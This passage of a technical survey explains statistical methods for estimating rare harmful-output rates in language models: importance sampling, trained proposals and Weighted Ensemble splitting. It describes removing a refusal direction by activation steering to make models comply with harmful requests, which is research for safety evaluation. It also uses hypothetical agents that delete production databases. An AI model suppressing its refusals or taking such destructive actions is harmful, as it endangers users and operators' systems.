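$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{Q(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

A small disagreement between the two models at each step therefore compounds. An example that Chatterjee and Diaconis use for a different purpose shows how fast. Both models have a vocabulary of two tokens. The target picks them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at every step, and the proposal picks each with probability 0.5, so each token multiplies the weight by 1.4 or 0.6. Every output counts as a failure here, which isolates the effect of length and makes the true answer 1.

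After 100 tokens, a typical output from the proposal contains 50 of each token and has a weight of (1.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or about 0.00016. The average weight is still exactly 1, because rare outputs with unusually many of the favoured token have very large weights. An estimate of this average from 1,000 outputs is typically about 0.3.

The divergence D is 0.082 per token and adds up over the output, so e^D is about 2 for ten tokens, 3,700 for a hundred and 14 million for two hundred. Chatterjee and Diaconis drew up to a million samples in the hundred-token case. The standard deviation estimated from the sample stayed fairly small at every sample size, including those where the actual error was large.

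The importance weight of a harmful output depends on how the two models' probabilities differ at each word. If the proposal differed from the target only in how it chose the first word, only that word would contribute a factor other than 1 to the weight, however long the output was.

### How Angell and colleagues build a proposal

Angell and colleagues start with activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) as it writes. This leaves the weights unchanged and requires no training. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less. A strength setting controls how much of it they remove, and at zero the proposal is the same as the target.

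Raising the steering strength increases s, but it also increases c, because the proposal's harmful outputs become less like the ones the target would write. Angell and colleagues therefore bring the steered model closer to the target in two ways.

The simpler one is to have the steered model write the first few tokens and the target model write the rest. Each token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight is the product of the ratios for the steered tokens alone.

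The first section's example shows why this can be enough. A compliant opening had probability 0.001 and led to a harmful output half the time, so r was 0.0005. If the steered model raises the probability of that opening to 0.5 and the target writes the rest, a quarter of all outputs are failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Different failures occur in the same proportions as they do under the target, because the target writes everything after the opening. The identity gives a relative variance of 1/0.25 − 1 = 3, so 500 outputs give an error of about 8%, compared with 200% for plain sampling.

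The method's main weakness is that it can miss outputs that begin as refusals and turn harmful later. If one refusal in 10,000 did this, such outputs would make up about a sixth of r. The proposal begins with a refusal half the time and does nothing to make the later turn more likely, so only about 2.5% of runs of 500 outputs would include such a case. The other runs would leave that sixth out of the estimate.

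The second adjustment mixes the two models at every token. With a mixing share α, the next-token probabilities are

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(y_t)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(y_t)+\alpha\,P(y_t)$$

where both models condition on the same prompt and prefix. Any token that the target can produce then has a positive probability, which secures the support condition. The ratio at each step is also at most 1/α. Over a whole output, though, the limit is only (1/α)^T. At α = 0.5 and 100 tokens that is about 10³⁰, so it gives no practical protection.

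Mixing whole outputs would give a much stronger limit. Before each output, the tester could toss a coin to decide whether the target or the steered model writes all of it, then compute Q as the average of the two models' probabilities. No weight could exceed 2, and the relative variance would be at most about twice that of plain sampling, however bad the steered model was. But with the lopsided proposal, this would raise the chance of seeing a hedged answer in 500 outputs from 0.05% to only about 2%, and the estimate would still usually be too low.

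### Choosing the settings

The pipeline now has three settings: the steering strength, the number of steered tokens and the mixing share. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. It looks for the combination whose proposal has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal. This divergence is the D of Chatterjee and Diaconis, so minimising it in effect minimises the number of samples required. Beh and colleagues add that any proposal with a smaller D than plain sampling must also fail at least as often as the target.

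The ideal proposal is out of reach, but the part of D that depends on the setting can be written as an average over the target's failures, and importance sampling can estimate that average. Angell and colleagues draw k outputs, each from a proposal with randomly chosen settings. They then give every candidate setting φ the score

$$\hat L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i)\,\ln Q_{\phi}(y_i\mid x)$$

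and keep the one with the lowest score. Only harmful outputs contribute. Each has a weight that reflects how likely the target was to write it, so the winning setting is the one that gives high probability to the failures the target would really produce. Scoring a candidate takes one pass of the model over each stored output, with no new sampling.

Angell and colleagues do this on 10% of the prompts, then use the single best setting for all of them. At 500 outputs per prompt, the chosen proposal had the lowest error on every model they tested, compared with a range of fixed steering strengths.

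This search cannot correct for failures missing from its data. If the k outputs include some hedged answers, the balanced proposal from the earlier table scores much better than the lopsided one. If they include only blunt answers, the lopsided proposal scores better, because it gives those answers a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.05 under the balanced one. Yang and colleagues similarly object that both the steering directions and the tuning need examples of the failure, and that finding examples of a rare enough failure is itself a rare-event problem. Their alternative trains the proposal by gradient descent and needs no such examples.

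### How well it worked

The main test used the same 313 harmful requests and five models as the repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from the proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the failure rate among 10,000 outputs sampled directly from the model. The two were close for most requests. At equal sample sizes, weighted estimates were also closer than plain ones to the 10,000-output failure rate. Importance sampling with 500 outputs found far more requests with a non-zero failure rate than plain sampling with 1,000.

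They then tested sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination (making things up), neither of which requires a harmful request. For each trait they used 20 harmless but leading prompts, such as a question about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the steering here added a direction for the trait. A larger model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence requirement matters because strong steering can produce nonsense that a judge might otherwise count as a failure.

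Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size in these tests. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the much rarer trait, as the variance identity would suggest. If a trait appears in a fifth of all answers, plain sampling has a relative variance of only 4, so a proposal has little room to improve on it.

Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. These factors compare 500 to 1,000 proposal outputs with the 10,000 in the reference run, so they depend partly on the length of that run. They also don't account for the computation each output requires. Calculating a weight takes token probabilities from both models, and where the pipeline mixes the two, both must run at every step.

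### What the tests could not check

The 10,000-output reference is too noisy for the rarest failures, and leaving out the requests where it was zero made the comparison harder to interpret. If a request has r = 10⁻⁵, the reference run finds no failure about nine times in ten, and the request drops out of the comparison. Otherwise it usually finds one, which makes the reference 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. A correct weighted estimate would then look ten times too low. An under-covering proposal also makes estimates look too low, so for rare failures we can't tell from the comparison which problem we are seeing. Leaving out the zeros also removed 257 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models.

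A single judge error can make this estimate far too high. With the balanced proposal, a genuine failure has a weight of 0.0002 and a refusal has a weight of about 2, so one wrongly flagged refusal counts as much as 10,000 genuine failures. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, r as defined by the judge's labels doubles, but only about 2.5% of runs with 500 outputs will contain such a mistake. Most estimates will therefore be unaffected by these mistakes, and a few will be about 40 times too high. A tester who finds one flagged output with a weight thousands of times larger than the rest should read it before reporting the estimate.

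Steering requires access to the model's weights, but Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might require only the ability to write the start of the model's answer and read its token probabilities. Liu and colleagues avoid a proposal by sampling only from the original model and using its internal activations to decide which partial outputs to continue.

All the tests put single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Angell and colleagues write out how the weights would extend to reasoning models and to conversations, but they didn't test either extension. The weight would then be a product over the whole reasoning text or over every turn, where small disagreements between the two models add up fastest.

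The estimates go far below the range that these checks cover. For one StrongREJECT request about demeaning people because of their gender, Angell and colleagues report a failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, meaning that no output from the proposal counted as harmful. By the Markov argument, the Phi-4 estimate gives a lower bound of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Even 10,000 plain outputs with none harmful would only give an upper bound on r of 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight orders of magnitude above the estimate.

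## Training the proposal model for rarer events and longer outputs

Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their steered proposals. For refusals, these are easy to get, because public lists of harmful requests supply the steering direction and the steered model then fails often. But suppose the failure is an agent (a model that runs commands on a computer) deleting a production database. If r(x) is 10⁻⁹, a billion ordinary outputs contain one example on average, and nobody knows in advance which change to the activations would make the agent delete the database.

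Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call Iterative Unalignment. A tester who has never seen the failure can often still name a step that must come before it, and may be able to measure how likely that step is directly from the model's token probabilities.

### A signal that need not define the failure

The proposal in Iterative Unalignment is a copy of the target model whose weights Yang and colleagues change slightly using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. Each change shifts the next-token probabilities after every possible prefix at once. The result is still an ordinary language model, so the tester can sample from it token by token and compute the exact probability of each output. The importance weights are therefore exact and the estimate is unbiased, no matter how well the training went.

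Training can't simply maximise the failure rate. Nearly every batch contains no failures, so the measured rate is zero and gives no hint about how to change the weights. Yang and colleagues keep the judge as the only definition of failure and guide the training with a separate stand-in signal, which they call a surrogate. In their simplest tests, a "failure" means that a particular token v appears anywhere in an output of L tokens. The signal is the average log-probability of that token:

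$$S(y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln Q(v\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This signal has a value for every output, whether or not v appears in it. If the probability of v rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at each step, v will still not appear in any practical sample, but the signal increases by 2.3. The gradient also doesn't shrink as the token gets rarer, because the derivative of v's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − Q(v), which is almost exactly 1 for any rare token.

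Researchers had already used gradients to build proposals over prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) measures how each input token affects the score of one target token, then draws random prompts that favour the tokens that raise that score. Iterative Unalignment keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model instead.

Real failures are harder to turn into a training signal. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. The agent can't cause this failure without issuing the command, so the command's probability is a usable signal, even though it also rewards attempts that fail because the agent lacks permission.

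Those extra attempts do little damage. Suppose a proposal covers every kind of failure in the right proportions, but nine in ten of its outputs are harmless. The judge scores the harmless ones as zero, and by the variance identity the tester needs 900 outputs for a relative error of 10%. A proposal that misses a common kind of failure is far worse, as the lopsided one in the previous section showed. The signal must therefore be high for every important kind of failure, even if it is also high for some harmless outputs.

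For refusals, one signal would be the probability of a compliant opening, but it would miss harmful answers that begin with a disclaimer, like the hedged ones in the previous section's example.

Yang and colleagues ran a small test of mismatched signals. They trained one proposal on the token "connect" and used it to estimate five events. The error was lowest for the event that matched the signal, and it grew when other tokens also counted as a hit or when the event required further tokens. Liu and colleagues describe the same issue as a general weakness of methods that rely on a proposal, because a proposal built for one definition of failure may no longer work if the definition changes. A stricter judge or a revised safety policy would be such a change.

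### One round of training

Each round has four steps.

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal. Record each one's importance weight and the judge's verdict.
2. Compute the signal S for each output, and a penalty R for how far the proposal has moved away from the target model.
3. Change the proposal's weights a little in the direction that raises the average of S − λR. The text of the 128 outputs stays fixed during this step, because a gradient cannot pass through the random draw of a token.
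4. Adjust λ, the strength of the penalty.

The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position in the output:

$$R(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v}Q(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{Q(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{P(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The subscript "<t" on y denotes the prefix before position t, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A single ten-token output from GPT-2 Small therefore lets us compare the models on 10 × 50,257 token probabilities, not just those of the ten sampled tokens. The average of R over outputs from the proposal equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target. This is the reverse of the divergence D in the previous section, which averages over the target's failures.

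The right λ is hard to guess. In a comparison with fixed settings, Yang and colleagues found that a weak penalty let the proposal pile up on a few ways of failing, which led to severe underestimates, while a strong one left too few failures to count. They adjust λ by the effective sample size, expressed as a share of the outputs. Until a tenth of the batch fails, they compute it over the whole batch with a target of 0.5%. After that they compute it over the failures alone with a target of 10%. The update is

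$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\exp\!\big(0.01\times(\text{target}-\text{measured share})\big)$$

so λ rises when the weights are too uneven and falls when they are more even than necessary.

With these settings, the control is loose. The effective sample size of 128 outputs is always at least one, or 0.78% of the outputs. That is already above the first target, so early in training the rule as printed can only lower λ. Later it can raise λ by at most 0.1% per round. For the single-token events, λ starts at 10, so the rule mostly relaxes an initially heavy penalty.

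After 300 rounds, or 38,400 outputs, Yang and colleagues freeze the proposal, draw a fresh sample and compute the ordinary weighted estimate.

### Which distance a batch can measure

The variance of the final estimate depends on the chi-square distance c between the two models' mixtures of failures, so it may seem odd to penalise a different distance. The lopsided proposal from the previous section shows why. Of the target's failures, 10% are blunt and 90% hedged. Of the proposal's failures, all but two in a million are blunt. Suppose for the moment that we know these proportions. The two distances then break down as follows:

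| | Blunt failures contribute | Hedged failures contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.81 | 405,000 | 405,000 |
| Reverse KL | 2.30 | −0.00003 | 2.30 |

A batch of 128 outputs from this proposal contains about 64 blunt failures and almost certainly no hedged ones. Without any hedged failures, the batch's chi-square estimate is half a million times too low, but its reverse KL estimate is still correct to two decimal places. Reverse KL weights each kind of failure by how often the proposal produces it, so the failures that contribute most to it are the ones in the batch.

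Reverse KL is easy to measure because it almost ignores failures that the proposal doesn't produce. If the proposal stopped producing hedged answers, the chi-square distance would be infinite, but the reverse KL would still be 2.30. The penalty therefore discourages the proposal from concentrating on blunt answers, but a low value doesn't show that the proposal covers every kind of failure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't bring back a kind of failure that the signal systematically misses.

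In practice nobody knows the target's mixture of failures, so the penalty R covers whole outputs, harmless ones included. Some of it is then unavoidable. Raising a failure rate from r to s costs at least

$$s\ln\frac{s}{r}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

even if the proposal keeps all the proportions within failures and within harmless outputs. For r = 10⁻⁹ and s = 0.3 that is about 5.6. Any movement beyond this minimum is distortion, which is what the penalty is there to limit.

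Yang and colleagues also tried other penalties. Measuring the distance on the target's own outputs worked badly because those outputs almost never contain the failure. Applying the penalty only to failures also worked badly, because early batches contain none and so nothing restrains the training. A chi-square penalty summed over positions left the weights of failures spread over many more orders of magnitude. But swapping the direction of the KL at each position, while still sampling from the proposal, made little difference in their comparison. The estimate was 0.94 of the true probability, against 0.98 with the original direction. Sampling from the proposal seems to matter more than the direction of the KL.

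### Tests on events with known probabilities

Checking an estimate of 10⁻⁹ by plain sampling would take about 10¹¹ outputs to reach a relative error of 10%. Yang and colleagues instead chose events whose probability they could estimate with far fewer outputs. To find the chance that a token v appears, they sample ordinary outputs from the target and, at every position before v first appears, add the probability that v comes next. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that v appears, and every output contributes to the estimate even if it doesn't contain v. The same outputs can be used for every token in the vocabulary. With 1,024,000 outputs, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event of probability 4 × 10⁻⁹.

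The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Of these, 246 occurred when a particular token appeared in the output, and 63 occurred when a simple word-counting classifier gave the output a high enough profanity score. The last ten required three particular words to appear, either in a set order or in any order. Outputs were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long on GPT-2 and 10 tokens long on Gemma-2.

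One of the single-token events has a probability of 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ under GPT-2. After training, the token appeared in 26% of the proposal's outputs, about 18 million times as often as under GPT-2, and the weighted estimate of its probability was 1.29 × 10⁻⁸.

Across the 60 GPT-2 single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 outputs of the trained proposal had an average 95th-percentile error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. For a typical event, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Plain sampling with 128 outputs would almost always give an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues trained once per event and method, so the percentile covers variation between repeated samples from one trained proposal but not variation between training runs.

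They also counted how many outputs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten. All results in this table are for GPT-2, and the last column compares total computing time, including training.

| Event | r | Plain sampling | Trained proposal | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
| One token, 50-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
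| Three words in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three common words in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |

For the single-token events in the first two rows, the average saving was above 800× at every output length and accuracy level Yang and colleagues plotted. At ten tokens, that means under four minutes on one graphics processor instead of more than four and a half days.

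Training a single-token proposal takes as long as generating about 46,000 plain outputs, or about 69,000 for the three-word events (last row). By the rule of three, plain sampling needs about 3/r outputs to get within a factor of ten, so training saves time only when r is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. At r = 10⁻⁴, training would take longer than plain sampling, but Angell and colleagues report that 500 steered outputs are enough. They also choose one steering setting for all their prompts, whereas Yang and colleagues train a new proposal for each event. At the 45 minutes that Yang and colleagues report for Gemma-2, training one for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests would take nearly ten days on a single processor, even for ten-token outputs.

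Simpler proposals did worse. Yang and colleagues used the same training to learn a single vector added to the model's activations or to its logits. Both versions lost more of their advantage as the accuracy target tightened. With 50-token outputs, two versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain over plain sampling. The Markov chain sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) found no hits for events with probability below about 10⁻⁵, even with a slightly larger computing budget. Yang and colleagues did not compare against Angell and colleagues' method, saying that it needs examples of the failure.

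### How far the tests are from real failures

None of these events is a harm. Yang and colleagues picked them because they could check the results, and they describe finding events that are realistic, rare and verifiable as a research topic of its own. The choice also helps the method, because for a single-token event the token's own probability is a nearly perfect training signal. No similar formula gives the probability of a judge's verdict on a whole answer.

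The profanity events are the closest to a judge's verdict, and the case for training is weakest for them. At the strictest threshold on GPT-2, with ten-token outputs, the trained proposal needed 64 outputs, while plain sampling needed 34,858. But generating those 34,858 outputs takes less time than training took for the single-token events. Even the rarest profanity event, with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵, was too common for training to save time.

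A failure's rate is harder to estimate when the failure can happen in several ways. In the table above, the any-order event is about three times as common as the ordered one but needs nearly four times as many outputs, because the proposal has to cover every ordering. The same pattern appears in actual code. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied insecure code from models fine-tuned to write secure code, and built the proposal by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning. Importance sampling was accurate when the model filled in one short expression and could fail in only one way, such as comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test. Some of its estimates were far off for whole function bodies, which can be insecure in several ways.

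It is also unclear how well the trained proposal would work on larger models and longer outputs. It needed 1,445 outputs on Gemma-2 and 349 on GPT-2 for events of similar rarity. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary, 256,000 tokens, may be part of the reason for the difference. Both models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and the outputs were only 50 tokens long, about a short paragraph.

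### Reasoning, conversations and agents

A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. In the extension that Angell and colleagues propose, the judge may read only the answer, but the importance weight has to cover both the reasoning and the answer. A weight for the answer alone would vary less, but computing it would require summing the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to that answer.

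That makes length a serious problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule is that an estimate needs roughly e^D outputs, so 1,000 outputs allow a total divergence D of about 6.9. This is 0.14 per token for a 50-token output, but only 0.0014 per token for a 5,000-token reasoning text. At that length, the proposal would have to be almost identical to the target nearly everywhere and differ only at the few points that decide whether the output fails. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the savings persisted from 10 to 50 tokens, which they suggest may be because the penalty acts at every position, but nobody has shown that the savings would persist at 5,000.

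Conversations add a second participant. Angell and colleagues' proposal is to let a program or another model play the user. Write hₜ for the conversation up to the user's message number t, yₜ for the model's reply, and U for the simulated user's probabilities. For a conversation with n replies, the weight is

$$\frac{\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid h_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}U(x_{t+1}\mid h_t,y_t)}{\prod_{t=1}^{n}Q(y_t\mid h_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}U(x_{t+1}\mid h_t,y_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_t\mid h_t)}{Q(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

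The user's probabilities cancel because the same simulated user answers both models. The same algebra works for an agent, with a file system or a website in the user's place. The calculation doesn't require the probability that a website returns a given page, as long as the page depends only on what the agent has done and not on which model is running it. Only the tokens the model writes contribute factors to the weight, as Yang and colleagues point out for long prompts. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of web pages and writes 500 tokens of commands therefore has a weight with 500 factors.

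But because the environment's probabilities cancel, the proposal can't make rare events in the environment more frequent. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files only when a server times out at a particular moment, which happens once in 100,000 runs. However the tester changes the model, at most one run in 100,000 will fail. The tester could make timeouts more frequent in the simulation, but would then have to know the ratio of the timeout probabilities and include it in the weight. The estimate also applies only to the simulated user. If real users push harder or give up sooner, r will be different for them.

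Finding a signal is also harder over several turns. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often users jailbreak a model in conversation, notes that no natural score measures how close a conversation is to a jailbreak. It learns a score from the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies unsafe content. It finds that the pattern to look for changes with the attack strategy and the turn, so a signal that works on the first reply may fail on later ones.

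Running such a proposal is also dangerous in a way that sampling text is not. If the target deletes a database once in a billion runs, a good proposal might delete it in a quarter of its runs, so the tester has to use a sandbox with no real systems attached. Any difference between the sandbox and the real system that affects the agent's behaviour changes the probability being estimated.

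## Splitting partial outputs and Markov chain sampling

Importance sampling changes the model so that it fails more often, and the tester then has to correct for the change. In splitting, the unmodified target model writes every token, and the tester saves work by choosing which partial outputs to continue more than once. Splitting therefore needs no steering direction or training run, and its weights involve no token probabilities that could compound over a long output.

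### A rare event as a chain of commoner ones

Suppose a harmful output has to pass through a recognisable halfway stage, such as a first paragraph that starts to comply. The failure probability is then a product:

$$r(x)=\Pr(\text{reach the stage})\times\Pr(\text{harmful output}\mid\text{stage reached})$$

Suppose r = 10⁻⁴ and both factors equal 10⁻². The model writes 1,000 partial outputs up to the halfway point, and about ten of them reach the stage. The tester copies those ten until there are 1,000 partial outputs again, and the model finishes each copy with fresh random draws. About ten of the copies end in harm, so the estimate is 10/1,000 × 10/1,000 = 10⁻⁴.

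Each fraction has a relative variance of (1 − 0.01)/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.099. The relative variances of the two factors add, apart from a small cross term, so the product has a relative variance of about 0.198 and a relative error of about 44%. Plain sampling with 2,000 outputs has a relative error of about 224%, and would need about 50,000 outputs to match that 44%. This comparison slightly favors plain sampling, because 2,000 half-length pieces use only as many tokens as 1,000 complete outputs.

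The advantage over plain sampling grows as the failure gets rarer. With K steps, each of probability p, and n partial outputs per step, the relative variance is roughly K(1 − p)/(np). For example, a failure with r = 10⁻⁸ could consist of eight steps of probability 0.1. With 1,000 partial outputs per step, or 8,000 in total, the relative error is about 27%. Plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion outputs to reach the same error.

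All this assumes that the partial outputs that reach a stage are equally likely to end in harm. Suppose instead that, in the first example, one in a hundred of the partial outputs at the halfway stage is certain to end in harm and the rest are certain not to. The average chance of harm from that stage is still 10⁻². But only ten partial outputs reach the stage, and in about nine runs out of ten, none of them will end in harm. Copying each of them a hundred times then produces a thousand harmless outputs and an estimate of zero. The relative error is above 300%, which is worse than that of plain sampling with 2,000 outputs.

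A single unlikely word is another obstacle. In the example from the first section, a compliant opening had probability 0.001 and led to harm half the time. A one-word opening has no intermediate stage to split at, so splitting can't help until the model samples that word. With 1,000 starts, the model never samples it in 37% of runs, and the relative error is about 100%, compared with 141% for 1,000 plain outputs. The steered opening in that example had a relative error of 8% with 500 outputs because steering raised the probability of the word. Splitting therefore suits failures that develop over many tokens, but many refusals are decided in the first few.

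### From particle physics to image classifiers

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues trace the idea to 1951 work in physics by Kahn and Harris on how often particles get through a barrier. They use a modern version to measure how often neural networks fail on random inputs. In their image tests, each input was a photograph with small random changes to its pixels. The score was the margin by which the network rated a wrong label above the original one, and zero or more counted as a failure.

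Their procedure splits by score. It draws a set of random images, sets a threshold that only the highest-scoring tenth pass, discards the rest and copies the survivors back up to the original number. The copies are identical, so the procedure makes many small random changes to each one, rejecting any that would lower its score below the threshold. It repeats this with higher and higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero. Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. After six full rounds and a last one in which 30% pass, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

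One test used a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties that were simple enough to verify by exact methods. Some inputs violated 172 of these properties. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property found no violations for the eight properties where they were rarest. Splitting found violations for all 172 and took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers with up to about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

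The estimate is unbiased only if the score varies continuously and the random changes between rounds spread the copies perfectly over everything above the threshold. Webb and colleagues found biases when the share of copies passing the threshold was too large, and they needed more changes per copy for images with more pixels.

When splitting a language model's partial output, the copies don't need to be perturbed, because the model samples each continuation at random. But it is harder to tell which partial outputs to copy than it is with a classifier, which gives a score for every input. A judge that labels only finished outputs doesn't show which partial ones are close to becoming harmful.

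### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues adapted a form of splitting called Weighted Ensemble, which dates from 1996 and simulations of proteins binding to each other. The tester keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, N, each with a weight. The weights always add up to 1, and each starts at 1/N. At chosen points in the text the procedure goes through these steps:

1. Extend. The target model continues every partial output to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
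2. Group. The tester sorts the partial outputs into groups that seem to have similar prospects of ending in harm.
3. Resample. Every group gets a share of the N places, in these experiments about the same number each. The tester fills a group's places by drawing from its members with replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.
4. Split the weight. The copies in a group share that group's total weight equally.

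After the last extension, the estimate is the total weight of the outputs that the judge flags.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial outputs look like refusals and ten do not. The groups have weights 0.99 and 0.01, and each gets 500 copies, so each copy has a weight of 0.00198 in the refusing group and 0.00002 in the other. If five copies in the other group and none in the refusing group end in harmful outputs, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001. With the probabilities of the earlier example, its relative error is about 55%, compared with 316% for 1,000 plain outputs of the same total length.

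The refusing group keeps half the places, so the procedure can still find a refusal that later turns harmful. But if such cases are rare, most runs will miss them, as with a steered opening.

### Why any grouping gives an unbiased estimate

Let ψᵢ be the chance that partial output i becomes a harmful output when the target model completes it, and let S = Σ wᵢψᵢ over all N partial outputs. At the start, every partial output is empty, so each ψᵢ equals r(x), and so does S. At the end, ψᵢ is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 otherwise, so S is the estimate. The estimate therefore equals r(x) on average if no step changes S on average.

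Extension leaves the average alone because the model itself writes the new text. A prefix with ψ = 0.01 may move up to 0.5 or down to 0.0001, but the average over its possible continuations is 0.01 by definition. For resampling, take a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to member i with probability wᵢ/W and carries weight W/n, so the group's expected contribution is

$$n\cdot\frac{W}{n}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W}\,\psi_i=\sum_i w_i\psi_i$$

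which is what it contributed before. Neither the rule for grouping nor the number of places appears in the result. The tester may even invent the groups after looking at the partial outputs, provided that the choice uses only the text so far and every occupied group gets at least one place.

Grouping does affect the variance. Resampling one group adds (W²/n)·V, where V is the variance of ψ among its members. If all members have the same ψ, V is zero and resampling adds no variance. A useful grouping therefore only has to put prefixes with similar ψ together, which is easier than estimating ψ. Extending the prefixes also adds variance, in proportion to each prefix's squared weight. Copying reduces this variance by spreading the weight over many low-weight prefixes where the outcome is still uncertain.

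Liu and colleagues considered two signals for grouping prefixes. One is the judge's score on the unfinished text, which is not very informative early on, when a short prefix contains nothing harmful yet. The other is the model's internal activations, which earlier research had found to contain some information about how safe the finished answer will be. Their preferred version groups prefixes with similar activations at the early checkpoints and uses the judge's score later. The grouping needs no training, but it does need access to the model's internals. A tester without that access could use the judge's score throughout, if the service allows them to continue a partial output.

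### What Weighted Ensemble gained

The first tests used TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and a toxicity classifier to judge its outputs. For one prompt, about a girl who finds an old cabinet, plain sampling of 1,048,576 outputs gave an estimated failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Every other method got 14,336 samples per run, and Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with 40 random seeds. The gain in the table is the variance of plain sampling at that budget divided by the method's variance. They report the gain only for Weighted Ensemble, and the figures for plain sampling and the two proposal-based methods follow from the same formula.

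| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score (best setting) | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score (weakest listed setting) | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
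| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues' method) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

The gain of 2.16 is modest, making 14,336 samples equivalent to about 31,000 plain ones, and it comes from the best of several settings. The choice of groups matters a great deal, as the theory predicts, and two of the groupings did worse than not resampling at all. Both proposal-based methods had a wider spread than plain sampling would have, so beating them is only weak evidence in favor of Weighted Ensemble.

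The average estimates are hard to rank because the reference probability is imprecise. The reference, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from 13 failures in 1,048,576 outputs, and its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Apart from the random groups, every average in the table lies inside that interval. The reference is also far too imprecise to support the 1.0% relative error reported for one setting.

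The usual signs of a healthy sample are also misleading here. In the best setting, 77% of the final outputs were harmful and the effective sample size was 752, but the spread between runs was still about 1.6 times the true value. Many of those harmful outputs were copies that shared an ancestor, so they were not independent. The random grouping had the widest spread of all, yet it also had the largest effective sample size, 4,085. A tester who uses splitting should repeat the whole run several times and compare the results.

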